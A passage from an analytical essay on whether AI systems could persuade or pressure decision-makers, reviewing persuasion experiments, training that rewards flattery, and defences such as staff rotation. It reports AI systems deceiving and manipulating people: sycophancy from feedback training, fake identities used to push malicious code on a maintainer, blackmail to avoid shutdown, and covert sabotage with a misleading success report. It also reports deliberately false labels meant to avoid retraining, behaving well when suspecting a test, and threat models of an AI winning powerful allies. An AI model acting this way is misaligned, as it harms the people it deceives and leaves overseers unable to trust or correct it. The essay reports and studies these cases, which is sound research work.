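This is good evidence that a chatbot company would struggle to change a country's politics by stealth. Tadepalli likewise finds no sign that AI is as persuasive in the real world as it is in experiments. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, also doubts that AI out-persuades professionals in real life yet, and counts building relationships and capturing attention as persuasion skills.

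But an AI system that advises a board already has the board's attention, because the directors have asked for its view on the decision it is trying to influence, and reading the answer is part of their job. Their situation is closer to the single open conversation than to the eight weeks of passing remarks, except that they may not realise the system is trying to persuade them.

### Officials, long relationships and offers of gain

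None of these experiments tested trained decision-makers with something to lose. The people in the contest with the debaters earned about £12 an hour for giving opinions on policies they had no power over. Knowing the subject might help an official a little, since the AI models' lead over humans was 5.4 percentage points among people who knew more about the issue and 7.0 points among those who knew less. But 5.4 points is still a clear lead, and even the better-informed participants were not specialists.

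The effect of long relationships on persuasion is almost as poorly understood. The voters in the basic income experiment used their assistant for 12 weeks, and those who trusted it more were not clearly easier to influence. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked with a language model about their relationships on five consecutive days. How close they felt to the model, and how useful they found it, depended more on repeated contact than on whether it had personal information about them. The study did not test persuasion. Familiarity may also make human rivals more persuasive. The debaters and canvassers were strangers to the people they talked to, and an AI system might find it harder to outdo a colleague whom a director has trusted for 20 years.

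Nearly all the evidence comes from text. *Whale You Go Green?* (2026) reports an experiment with 576 Americans in which people who talked to a visible character with a voice chose more sustainable products immediately afterwards than people who used a text chatbot. It made no significant difference whether the character looked like the actor Emma Watson or a beluga whale. But speech might remove part of AI models' advantage, because a 294-word reply takes about two minutes to say aloud, however quickly a model composes it.

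Researchers have also asked little of the people they tried to persuade. Signing a petition takes a minute, and the donations came out of bonuses of a few pounds at most. A director who lets an AI system sign contracts may be giving up her influence, and perhaps eventually her job. No comparable experiment has tested how far conversation can move someone towards a choice that harms them.

The AI models in these experiments also could not offer listeners any reward, such as shares, a promotion or a warehouse in their region. The bribery experiments did offer people money, but without a skilled persuader. A system that managed a company's investments could use both money and skilled persuasion in the same conversation, and nobody has measured how much stronger the combination would be.

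## Have AI systems tried to pressure or win over people without being told to?

In the persuasion experiments, researchers told the models what to argue for, so they did not test whether a model would start persuading people on its own. AI systems sometimes try to influence people because a user asks them to, and sometimes because training accidentally rewarded it. An agent may also choose influence as a way to complete its task. An agent is an AI system that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as email and a web browser.

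When an AI system manipulates someone at a user's request, its behaviour reveals little about its own aims. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) mentions a simulation in which Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro found a confidential personnel file to help a user blackmail a fellow board member over a vote. This is worrying for boards, but the user had chosen both the victim and the vote.

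### How training can reward flattery

The ratings that developers use to train chatbots can also reward flattery. If people give more thumbs-ups to praise than to criticism, training makes praise more common, even though no developer intended this. Models tuned to win over simulated customers and voters became more dishonest in much the same way.

A chatbot can get even more thumbs-ups by treating people differently. Suppose 1,000 people ask for help breaking a habit, and 20 of them would welcome an excuse to give in. If 70% of people approve of honest advice, giving it to everyone gets 700 thumbs-ups. Encouraging everyone's habit might please 19 of the 20 but only a tenth of the other 980, for a total of 117. A chatbot that can tell the groups apart, and encourages only the 20 while giving the rest honest advice, gets 705. The gain is tiny, but training favours whatever scores higher.

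In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained small language models on the approval of simulated users, in roles such as giving emotional support and making bookings. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users without being told to. One told a recovering addict to take some methamphetamine to get through the week. When only 2% of the users were susceptible to manipulation, the models learned to identify them and behaved properly with everyone else. An auditor who read 50 random conversations would have had more than a one-in-three chance of missing every susceptible user.

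Further safety training, or a second model that filtered out bad answers, helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others. The users were simulated, and the researchers had made some of them easy to manipulate, so the experiment shows that this kind of training can produce manipulation but not how often it does so in real products.

A real example soon followed. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, users complained of absurd flattery, and the company withdrew the update within days. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. That August it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, but restored the old model for paying customers within days after users campaigned for it. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 and did not restore it, despite protests.

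The first campaign led OpenAI's executives to reverse a decision, but there is no evidence that GPT-4o aimed at this. Some users missed its warmth, others had built their work around it, and OpenAI risked losing subscribers.

### The maintainer and the fake accounts

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how well several AI models could break into a practice computer network. One of them, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, pressured a real person who had nothing to do with the test. AISI's *Incident Report* describes this as the first time the institute had seen risks from autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting.

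The institute ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. It had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests. Agents went beyond the task and targeted real people or organisations in ten runs. Mythos 5 accounted for nine of these, out of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

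In the worst run, Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods, but they failed because the instructions had wrongly ruled out the intended solution. It then decided to get in through an open-source project, which is software that anyone can propose changes to. It proposed a harmful change, which needed approval from one of the project's maintainers. Maintainers decide which changes to accept, so they are decision-makers on a small scale.

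Mythos 5 researched the maintainers, opened an account under a false identity and emailed them as if it were a human user. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) reports that an outside developer tested other code the model had uploaded and warned the maintainers that it was malicious. Mythos 5 then invented a second person, who emailed to vouch for the change and endorsed it in the public discussion. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that when a reviewer pointed out problems, the model called them an "honest mistake" and pretended to fix them while trying to put the malicious code back. It also edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer refused to approve the change, but Mythos 5 kept pressing until it reached its text limit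 and the run ended.

The deception was crude, and checking exposed it. The second identity used Cialdini's principle that people copy others, but it appeared after the warning. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, though it adds that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

The model had no instructions either to deceive people or to avoid deceiving them. UK AISI concludes that the deception was a by-product of pursuing the task. The faulty instructions don't fully explain this behaviour, because in some runs the agent overstepped even when it had what it needed to solve the task as intended. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" and had never before seen its models use this kind of pressure on real people. The Record notes that earlier deceptions documented by the evaluation organisation METR were aimed at automated graders.

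### What the replays showed

Both organisations replayed the run without real internet access and changed what the model knew, to test whether it would have stopped if it had understood that the maintainer was real. Their results seem to conflict at first. Bot Mutiny reports that in Anthropic's replays from early points in the run, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time. When Anthropic rewrote part of the model's earlier reasoning to mention possible harm to real people, the rate fell to 13%. But in replays that began midway through the attack or later, the model stopped on its own in only 2% of cases, or 5% when the record showed that it was dealing with real developers.

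*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes the institute's replays. When a long task no longer fits in a model's working memory, the model continues from a written summary. The researchers took the summary from the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit its harmful change, and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real, unconnected person. The model continued the attack in every replay, even when all 16 were included. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 replays.

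The researchers also gave Mythos 5 the same summaries and asked it about the attack. With about four additions, it answered more often than not that attacking would harm a real person and was outside the task. Its answers improved as the evidence grew, without any change in its conduct. A board that interviewed such a system about its principles would therefore learn little about how it acts partway through a difficult job. Five of the six other models in the main comparison showed a similar gap between answers and conduct, although for some of them it nearly disappeared when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real.

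The two sets of results are consistent if the timing of a warning matters. Anthropic's most effective edit came before the attack had begun, while the institute's came when the model was already committed to it. Anthropic suggests that a kind of momentum builds up. But timing may not be the whole explanation, because Anthropic changed the model's own reasoning, while the institute changed the model's notes.

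During the attack, Mythos 5 often wrote that the maintainer was a character planted by the test's designers. Järviniemi and colleagues list 15 bad arguments that models gave for this when asked. One was that the maintainer's profile invited contributions, as many real developers' profiles do. Another was that the maintainer could not be a stranger because responsible designers would never send the model to attack one, but the designers had not sent it there. None of the clearly bad arguments supported the conclusion that the person was real. Mythos 5 used more of them than less capable Claude models did, so lack of ability does not explain the pattern.

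The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to complete the task, but they don't have enough information about the model's training to be sure. If they are right, training may have favoured models that believe whatever allows them to finish. That would be a problem for overseers who monitor a model by reading its reasoning. In a separate incident, Anthropic's monitoring program would probably have missed Mythos 5's misconduct because the model had already explained it away.

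### Have newer models improved?

The institute also built 100 simulated scenarios in which a model could attack an outsider to solve its task. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code, and the main reason it gave for not going through with an attack. Some of these attempts involved no pressure on a person. Opus 4.8, for example, created a fake identity in 27% of runs but influenced a human reviewer in only 6%.

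| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
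| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

A model can score low for reasons other than restraint. GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, mostly because it expected to fail. Later OpenAI models delivered attacks more often. Opus 4.8 usually ran out of memory before its time was up, so its true attack rate may be higher. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that the results it was seeing were fabricated, so it may have treated the exercise as a game.

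The newest Claude models did far better. In Anthropic's own replays, too, newer models began the attack between 0% and 13% of the time. XenoSpectrum notes that Anthropic and the institute explain the improvement differently. Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed, while the institute cannot rule out that the models behaved well because they suspected they were being tested. The possibility of a test came up in only 2% of Mythos 5's runs, but much more often in its successors' runs.

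This suspicion has kept growing. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema complains that the company offers little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. Without one, an outsider can't tell whether a model has learned not to pressure people or only avoids it when it thinks it is being tested.

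### Blackmail in a staged office

The best-known examples of AI blackmail come from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), which gave 16 models access to a fictional company's email. In the main scenario, the emails showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose him in 96% of runs. Models from Google, OpenAI, xAI and DeepSeek did the same in 79% to 96%.

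The researchers had placed the secret where the model would find it, given the model a reason to resist and left it few milder options. They wanted to find out whether models would ever do such a thing, so the percentages don't predict how often an office assistant would. The models also didn't treat every scenario as real. In one version, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real and in about 7% of those where it concluded it was being tested.

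Lynch and colleagues write that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on these tests. That is encouraging, but the scenario is now famous, and a model may behave well only because it recognises it.

A similar case occurred outside the laboratory in February 2026, after an AI agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a change to matplotlib, widely used software for drawing charts, and a maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, rejected it. The agent then published a personal attack on him, which Lynch and colleagues describe as an attempt to coerce him into reversing the decision. Shambaugh did not reverse it. The agent's anonymous operator later said that nobody had ordered the attack, but the agent's standing instructions told it to have strong opinions and not to back down.

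### Cases that turned on money

Cases in which an AI system influenced people through their desire for gain are rarer, and humans heavily steered most of them. Andy Ayrey, a developer from New Zealand, trained a chatbot called Truth Terminal and set it up with an account on X in 2024. That July the investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in Bitcoin after it told him how it would use the money. In October an anonymous user created a joke cryptocurrency based on a theme in its posts, and Truth Terminal promoted the coin. The coin's total value passed $1 billion the following month. Followers who had bought early could profit by promoting it to others, whether or not they believed what they said.

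This case shows fairly well how greed can lead people to support an AI system. It is much weaker evidence that the system itself recruited them, because Ayrey screened the posts and controlled the wallet, a human had invented the coin, and Andreessen knew he was giving money to a chatbot.

Agents have also hired people. In a 2023 test before the release of GPT-4, the model got a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots. When he asked whether it was a robot, it claimed to have poor eyesight. The model came up with the lie itself, but researchers had pointed it towards the site. In 2026 the company Andon Labs put an AI agent in charge of a shop in San Francisco, where it advertised for staff, interviewed applicants and chose whom to hire. Andon Labs set the goal, supplied the money and remained the legal employer. The website RentAHuman, which opened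 that February, lets agents book people for physical errands, but a *Wired* reporter who offered his services there found mostly publicity work for AI start-ups.

Paying someone to run an errand is an ordinary inducement, and none of these agents paid an official for a decision. The closest an agent came to acting out of greed was in Vending-Bench, Andon Labs' simulated vending business. Andon Labs told Claude Opus 4.6 to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance. The model promised a customer a refund and then kept the money, lied to suppliers and organised a price-fixing ring with rival agents. Nobody had suggested these methods, but the instructions came close to inviting them, and the customers and suppliers were not real.

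### Why most known cases are crude

Fake accounts, blackmail and a public insult are the kinds of influence that people notice, so we can't tell from the known cases how often AI systems have tried something subtler. Suppose AI systems had made 100 crude attempts and 100 subtle ones, and people had caught 90 of the crude ones and 5 of the subtle ones. About 95% of the known cases would be crude, although half of all the attempts were subtle. The known cases would look much the same if hardly any system had tried anything subtle.

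Some known cases involve no attempt to influence anyone. In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5 told Philadelphia police that it might have seen someone near the scene of an unsolved killing. Its task was to invent and perform example tasks on random web pages, and it had come across a form for tips, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The statement was false, but it apparently had no purpose beyond filling in the form. The police system flagged the message as spam.

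AI systems have also used covert methods in simulations. Lynch and colleagues placed Gemini 3.1 Pro in a fictional research team at Google DeepMind, where it had objected to an experiment that would remove an AI model's ability to report on itself. The project lead overruled it and restricted its right to post. Gemini reasoned that if it cancelled the experiment openly, the team would restart it. It secretly replaced a file so that the experiment would run but do nothing, then reported that the run had completed successfully with no operational errors. The report was technically accurate but misleading. Gemini interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid the interference in 11 of them. Of the other 11 models, only one interfered covertly, in a single run, though many openly blocked or altered the work without permission.

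Gemini's motive was an objection to the experiment, so in this case an agent did pursue an aim that its overseers had rejected. The scenario encouraged this by giving Gemini a history of protest, and in 12 of the 20 runs Gemini wrote that it might be in a test.

Claude models also gave false reports to influence a decision that was not theirs to make. Lynch and colleagues asked them to label whether another AI system had followed its instructions. In every transcript, that system had refused on ethical grounds, so the correct label was "non-compliant". When the prompt said this label would be used to train such refusals out of future models, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of cases. When the prompt said the "compliant" label would be used that way instead, the error rate fell to 16.7%. Most of the Claude models behaved similarly, while models from other companies did so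 much less, perhaps because the transcripts involved values that Claude models hold strongly. When it could decline to label, Mythos Preview usually did, but it still gave the wrong label in 4.4% of cases.

These reports looked routine, unlike the emails to the maintainer. The researchers could detect the deception because they had set up the situation, knew the right answers and could read the models' reasoning. In the Gemini case, the fictional project lead also asked whether the run had used the approved files and whether the summary had left out any changes. Gemini then admitted what it had done and wrote that her questions had left it no room to lie by omission. If she had accepted the first report, she would have approved the result, and the transcript of their conversation would have shown nothing wrong.

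## How far could persuasion go beyond the best human persuaders?

Superpersuasion may already exist in a narrow sense, since the average AI model was more persuasive than every person Hackenburg and colleagues tested. But the people being persuaded had little at stake, and we don't yet know whether a much more capable system could get a decision-maker to do something she is determined not to do. People who argue about this are often thinking of different feats of persuasion.

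| Feat | Who can do it now? |
|---|---|
| Selling people something they were open to buying | Good salespeople and AI models |
| Winning followers who devote their lives to a cause | A few charismatic leaders, with some people and in the right circumstances |
| Winning millions of such followers, with a different approach for each | Nobody |
| Making people act against their character by means they don't understand | Nobody reliably; even hypnotists seem to need willing subjects |
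| Triggering any chosen action with the right words or sounds | Nobody, though some AI models have weaknesses of this kind |

The case for superpersuasion assumes only that a system could match the skill of a charismatic leader and apply it more widely. Sceptics tend to attack a stronger claim, that it could hypnotise people or control them totally.

### The case for superpersuasion

Even extraordinarily persuasive salespeople, politicians and cult leaders fail with most people, but probably few people could resist all of them. A system that had all their skills, and could tell which approach would work on each person, would succeed far more often than any one of them without inventing new techniques.

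A superintelligent system could also read years of a director's messages, build a simulation of her and try a thousand openings on it before speaking to her. Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary practised on a simulated player in much the same way. The superintelligent system would never get tired or lose its temper, and it could wait months for a better moment.

It is unclear how much of a famous persuader's success comes from skill. Rasputin had a hold over the Russian royal family largely because they believed he could heal their son, who had haemophilia. Others saw through him and murdered him. Hackenburg and colleagues' results also suggest that talent matters less than one might think. Individual persuaders typically differed from their group's average by only about 0.7 percentage points, and those who relied on stories, shared values or careful listening did no better than those who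 relied on information. If this is generally true, combining everyone's skills would add little. But a 14-minute chat is too short for a cult leader's methods to work, so these results are better evidence about debating than about how people become devoted to a leader.

Training such a system could also be difficult. A computer can check a mathematical proof at once, but it may take months to find out whether a conversation changed someone's life. This delay is an obstacle to training a system in slow persuasion, but less so in quick persuasion, since researchers have already made a small model much more persuasive by using a program that predicts the effect of each reply. A company that sold goods through a chatbot would get a clear signal from every purchase.

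### Why a modest edge might be enough

A system might not need to be much more persuasive than a good human lobbyist if it could approach many people. Suppose it has a 5% chance of turning any one powerful person into a reliable ally. If it approaches 50 people and their answers are independent, it has a 92% chance of winning over at least one. Even at 2% each, the chance is 64%. It could then put all its effort into helping that ally gain more power.

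The head of an AI company would be an obvious target, because he already wants to believe that his product is benign. Hundreds of millions of people talk to his company's models, which also write software that runs almost everywhere. A politician would be another target. Twentieth-century dictators gained enough power to direct whole economies, so a system that helped the right person take over a country would not itself need to persuade the rest of the population. Lenin failed for years to take power until a war made it possible, and a system could also wait for a crisis.

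One objection is that people compare notes and push back when strange things happen, whereas software detects a break-in only if somebody built it to. In the example with 50 targets, about 47 would refuse. If each of them had a 5% chance of reporting the approach, the chance that nobody would report it would be only about 9%. The dictators are also a biased sample, because few ambitious people succeed and most of those who fail are forgotten.

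A modest edge in persuasion is more dangerous when a system already has a legitimate reason to talk to the people it needs. Suppose three directors on the shipping company's board favour giving the system more authority, and it needs one more vote from the other four. An ordinary advocate with a 10% chance of persuading each of them would succeed 34% of the time. A system with a 15% chance would succeed 48% of the time. Nobody would report the attempt, because advising the board is the system's job.

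### Can words move someone who does not want to move?

The economist Bryan Caplan told the 80,000 Hours podcast that the most incredible intelligence in the universe could not find ten words that would make him kill himself. "Words don't work that way," he said. He is almost certainly right, but his example allows very few words, asks for the act he would resist most, and offers him nothing in return. A system trying to get a director's signature could talk to her for years and offer her enough to make signing worthwhile.

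In the same interview, Caplan described a slower kind of influence that he takes seriously. He thinks news can give people an overwhelmingly false picture of the world even when every story is true, and that a normal person who follows a biased source for long enough will find it hard not to absorb its views. A system that writes all of a board's briefing papers could be such a source.

The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, agreed about the ten words but worried about the number of AI systems, since people can copy them far faster than the human population grows. Caplan replied that he would not worry as long as humans had programmed the machines to serve human ends. He became more concerned when he imagined machines that their designers could no longer change or switch off. His optimism therefore depends more on people keeping control of AI than on any limit to persuasion.

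The web developer Maciej Cegłowski doubts that intelligence gives much control over an unwilling creature. In *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016), a talk about Bostrom's book, he imagines Stephen Hawking trying to get a cat into a carrier. Hawking could spend his whole career studying what motivates cats and still not talk the cat into it. Einstein could force the cat in, but he would be using his muscles rather than his intelligence. Cegłowski also questions whether a far more intelligent mind could think like a human any better than a human can think like a cat.

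MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017), from the institute where Yudkowsky and Soares work, points out that people, unlike cats, act on abstract ideas and chains of reasoning. Words can therefore persuade, hire or blackmail them. A system that needed a cat in a carrier could pay someone to put it there. Cegłowski also cites the Australian soldiers who failed to wipe out emus with machine guns in the 1930s. MIRI answers that repeated encounters favour the more intelligent side. For example, people first fought rats with clubs and cats, and later with traps, poison and birth control.

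The reply is a good answer to the cat example, but intelligence still can't make up for every restriction. Even the best chess program would lose to a mediocre player if it had only half its pieces. A system that can send only one short message to a suspicious stranger is similarly limited, though one that advises a board every day and manages its investments is far less restricted.

Cegłowski also argues that people can refuse to believe something even when they can't refute it. If strangers in robes come to the door and argue that a UFO is on its way, a sensible person may find no mistake in the argument and still conclude that they belong to a cult. This is a strong defence, and it doesn't require being cleverer than the persuader. But it depends on a warning sign such as the robes, and a familiar adviser asking for slightly wider spending powers gives no such warning.

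### Did evolution make people hard to fool?

Humans have long gained allies, mates and status by persuading one another, so there has been strong selection pressure for both persuasion and resistance to it. There was no such pressure for skill at advanced mathematics. One might therefore expect AI to overtake people later in persuasion than in mathematics, and by a smaller margin.

That is a fair reason to expect a lower ceiling, but evolution can only modify the animals it already has. Cegłowski himself observes that it produced the cheetah but had no direct path to the motorcycle. It also could not produce a persuader who remembers every email a person has written or holds a million conversations at once.

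The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier develops the evolutionary argument in more detail. Mercier (2017), in *How Gullible Are We?*, argues that well-adapted humans should be vigilant about what others tell them, because if listeners usually lost out by listening, they would have evolved to stop. Mercier (2020), in *Not Born Yesterday*, adds that almost all attempts at mass persuasion by religious leaders, politicians and advertisers fail. He thinks people more often go wrong by rejecting good information than by accepting bad information.

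Mercier told 80,000 Hours in 2024 that he was not worried about AI persuasion, though he said he knew little about language models. He agreed that its power would probably level off not far above that of the most charismatic humans, because the main limit is attention. Even if an AI model wrote the most persuasive political book in history, hardly anyone would read it. He expected any gain to come mostly from personal dialogue. The philosopher Peter Singer, for example, would presumably win over more of his readers if he could answer each one's objections. Mercier expected people to become stubborn rather than easily led if they noticed that they could no longer tell truth from trickery.

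Later experiments support part of this. *Just the Facts* (2026) tested which features of an AI model's conversations reduce people's belief in conspiracy theories. The effect was much weaker when the model could not use evidence or reasoned counterarguments, as expected if people respond to reasons. Roughly halving the length of its replies made no detectable difference.

But people did not become noticeably more resistant when the researchers told them that the model would try to persuade them. Belief still fell by 9.1 points, which was not detectably less than in the standard version. The model was arguing for the truth, so resisting it would not have helped anyone, but Costello and colleagues showed that AI models can also argue for falsehoods. Hackenburg and colleagues note that labelling messages as AI-generated has not made them less persuasive. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention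 helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a small amount of teaching does help people resist.

Mercier's theory is less reassuring for a board than for an electorate. Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* quotes his view that overcoming people's resistance takes "long-established, carefully maintained trust, clearly demonstrated expertise, and sound arguments". A company's AI adviser could have all of these, along with the directors' attention.

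The review accepts that people are not especially gullible but argues that deception works anyway, because deceivers exploit social rules and respect for status. Its best example comes from Mercier himself, who as a student gave €20 to a man who said he was a doctor and had lost his wallet. The man gave him a business card with a false number. Mercier explains that once he had accepted that the man was a doctor, trusting him with the money made sense, and calling him a fraud would have been embarrassing. A director might find it just as awkward to question a system that her colleagues have relied on for years.

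*The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse* (2026) proposes the still unconfirmed hypothesis that the training that makes chatbots useful may also give them qualities that bypass people's vigilance. Mercier's account of animal signals suggests how this could happen. Some gazelles jump on the spot when wild dogs approach, which shows that they are fit enough to escape. The dogs can rely on this signal because a sick gazelle can't produce it. A fluent, patient answer from an AI model isn't a reliable signal in the same way, because the model can produce one for either side of a question.

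### Can anyone predict a person well enough?

People are easier to manipulate when their reactions are predictable, but chaos limits prediction. In a chaotic system, tiny measurement errors grow exponentially, which is why weather forecasts do worse than historical averages after about ten days. If an error doubles every hour, one that starts at 1% reaches 100% in under seven hours. Measuring a thousand times more precisely would add only about ten hours, because ten doublings multiply an error by about 1,000. Greater intelligence can't remove this limit, and quantum physics rules out perfect measurement.

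Single neurons and small networks of them can behave chaotically, but they can also behave quite regularly. Nobody knows whether microscopic differences in a whole brain can grow large enough to change a person's decisions. If they can, even a superintelligent system could not know exactly what she will think next week.

A manipulator may not need such exact predictions. It might be enough to know a tendency, such as that a director nearly always gives way when she is the last to object. The system can also adjust as it goes, much as a good pinball player who can't predict the ball's path for long keeps it within reach of the flippers. In a conversation, each reply shows the system how the person is reacting, so it has to plan only the next step. Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary steered people with a model that predicted one move at a time.

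Chaos therefore makes it implausible that a single clever remark could determine someone's decision months later, but it protects people much less against an adviser they talk to every day.

### The man who meant to say no

In 2025 the newsletter writer for Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events, let its users spend a month trying to persuade him to settle a market as "yes". He had publicly promised to try very hard to settle it as "no", and would have put his chances of doing so at about 80%. Yudkowsky had suggested, in jest, that someone could test AI persuasion by running a market and settling it as "no" unless an AI talked them into "yes", and the newsletter writer wanted a human benchmark for comparison.

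A couple of hundred people placed bets. Some threatened him with bad ratings, and others offered cat pictures or supplies for an orphanage. One said he would cut off his own toes. The most persistent trader wrote every day, alternating between aggression and kindness. He used AI to write more messages and to search the man's online history for personal details. When they met, the trader turned out to be pleasant and to have a side bet with his son.

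On the last day, several users pledged money to charities the man thought effective, bringing the total to about $4,000. The persistent trader added that a "yes" would become part of his family's lore. The man was badly short of sleep and went to bed early, then settled the market as "yes" the next morning. He later guessed that people would have given about half the money anyway.

He concluded that persuasion works like a thermostat. The harder one side pushed, the harder the other side pushed back, and both could offer bribes or make threats. He expected similar pushback if an AI system flooded social media with mildly persuasive political messages. He also found that bribery worked much better when combined with other kinds of persuasion.

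Other readers doubted that his experience proved much. One pointed out that peer pressure works in the opposite way to a thermostat, because once one person urges a friend to drink, others join in, and that many advertisements provoke no reaction. The same reader argued that if $4,000 can buy an experiment's result, it mainly shows one man's price, and that someone who had held out would have drawn the opposite lesson.

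The outcome also fits poorly with his own theory, because the "no" side lost even though it only had to hold him to what he already intended. He wasn't entirely determined to resist either, since he thought the exercise would be pointless if he couldn't be persuaded. The case shows how money, guilt and a personal connection can work together on someone who has little to lose, but it is almost no evidence of how a safety reviewer would respond to an AI system.

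### What would settle the dispute?

Much of the disagreement is over whether rivals can respond. If they can, two persuasive systems may only cancel each other out. Most persuasion experiments give each person a single persuader. A better test would have a strong AI model argue for a bad decision while a weaker model or a human argued against it, with each free to answer the other. Researchers could then widen the gap in ability. If people kept choosing well, counter-persuasion would be an effective safeguard. If they chose worse as the gap grew, it would protect them only from systems not much more capable than their critics.

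Part of the dispute is over what counts as persuasion. People who call superpersuasion impossible often mean persuasion by talk alone, while those who expect it may include bribery and blackmail. The newsletter writer wondered whether, if an AI model bribed him with $10,000, the persuasion should be credited to the model or to the cash. An experiment could separate the two by giving AI models and human negotiators the same budget and asking both to get people to agree to a sacrifice. Some of each group would use only conversation, some only money and some both. If the AI models did no better than humans with the same budget, the main danger would be a system's wealth. If they achieved much more per dollar, its skill would matter too.

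The AI-box role-plays required the gatekeeper to keep talking, and most experiments pay people to stay until the end. In ordinary life, people can end the conversation. Researchers could let participants leave at any time without losing pay, then count how many left and measure how far the persuader had moved them by then. They could also study what organisations do after catching an AI adviser slanting its advice. The freedom to leave would be a strong protection if companies promptly stopped using such systems, but not if they complained and carried on because their work depended on them.

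The number of people a system must persuade can matter more than its skill. In the boardroom example, a system with a 15% chance of persuading each of four directors had a 48% chance of getting one more vote. If it needed all four, its chance would be about 1 in 2,000. These figures assume that each director decides independently, but one convert might persuade the others, or one sceptic might warn them. Researchers could test this by having the same AI model lobby people separately and in committees whose members can talk in private, then counting how often it won one vote, a majority or everyone. Requiring more people to agree would add more protection than these figures suggest if committees resisted better than their members did alone, and less if opinions spread from the first convert.

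## What protects decision-makers?

A board can guard against a persuasive AI adviser by changing what its members stand to gain, what the adviser sends them, how they decide, or how developers train and test the system. Defences that work whether or not anyone notices manipulation should last longer than those that depend on noticing it, which will probably weaken as AI systems become more capable.

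### Changing what people stand to gain

Conflict-of-interest rules stop people from deciding matters in which they have a stake. At the shipping company, a director whose bonus depended on the system's savings would leave the room when the board voted on the system's authority. The rule works even if she believes the money hasn't influenced her. But someone has to know about her interest, and the hope of a new warehouse in her region is harder to define than a payment. If all seven directors own shares, a strict rule also leaves nobody to vote.

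Rules also need enforcement. *The behavioural foundations of international anti-bribery laws* (Alysandratos, Barr and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 2,506 people in nine countries. Bribery fell substantially when a monitor was present, because people expected the monitor to expose it. Better pay can also reduce bribery. In a laboratory study by van Veldhuizen, experienced players in the role of low-paid officials accepted 91% of bribes, compared with 38% for well-paid officials. Pure greed would not respond to a pay rise, so some of the temptation probably came from need or from feeling underpaid. Neither measure would help much against a system that could hide its payments or outbid any salary.

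Staff rotation is meant to weaken the trust between briber and official. *Staff Rotation* (Abbink, 1999) tested it after the German government decided to rotate staff in sensitive posts. Students played firms and officials for 30 rounds. If both stayed honest, each earned 36 units of play money per round. A firm could instead pay a bribe, which the experimenter tripled, and hope for a favourable decision that took 3 units from each of 16 other players. If the bribe was 6 and the official made the favourable decision, she and the firm each earned 48. But she would earn 54 if she kept the bribe and made the honest decision, so the firm had to trust her. Each accepted bribe also carried a 0.3% risk that both players would lose everything.

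Officials made the harmful decision in 43.3% of rounds when they stayed paired with the same firm throughout, compared with 14.3% when the computer formed new pairs every round. The average bribe offered also fell by 44% with new pairs, because an official who favoured a firm could no longer expect that firm to reward her in the next round.

Later experiments broadly agree. *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany* (Bühren, 2020) found that bribed officials in both countries returned the favour less often when they dealt with strangers. In *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle* (Fisar, Krčál and colleagues, 2020), rotation did not reduce the share of firms offering bribes, but officials accepted fewer bribes and made fewer harmful decisions. Some customs administrations already move officers between offices for this reason, according to U4, an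 anti-corruption research centre.

Rotation would do much less against an AI adviser that serves the whole organisation. A new official would use the same system her predecessor did, and it might already hold years of her emails. She would also know less about the job and depend more on the system's advice. The organisation would have to rotate the adviser as well, for example by switching between systems from different developers that share no records.

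### When a second signature helps

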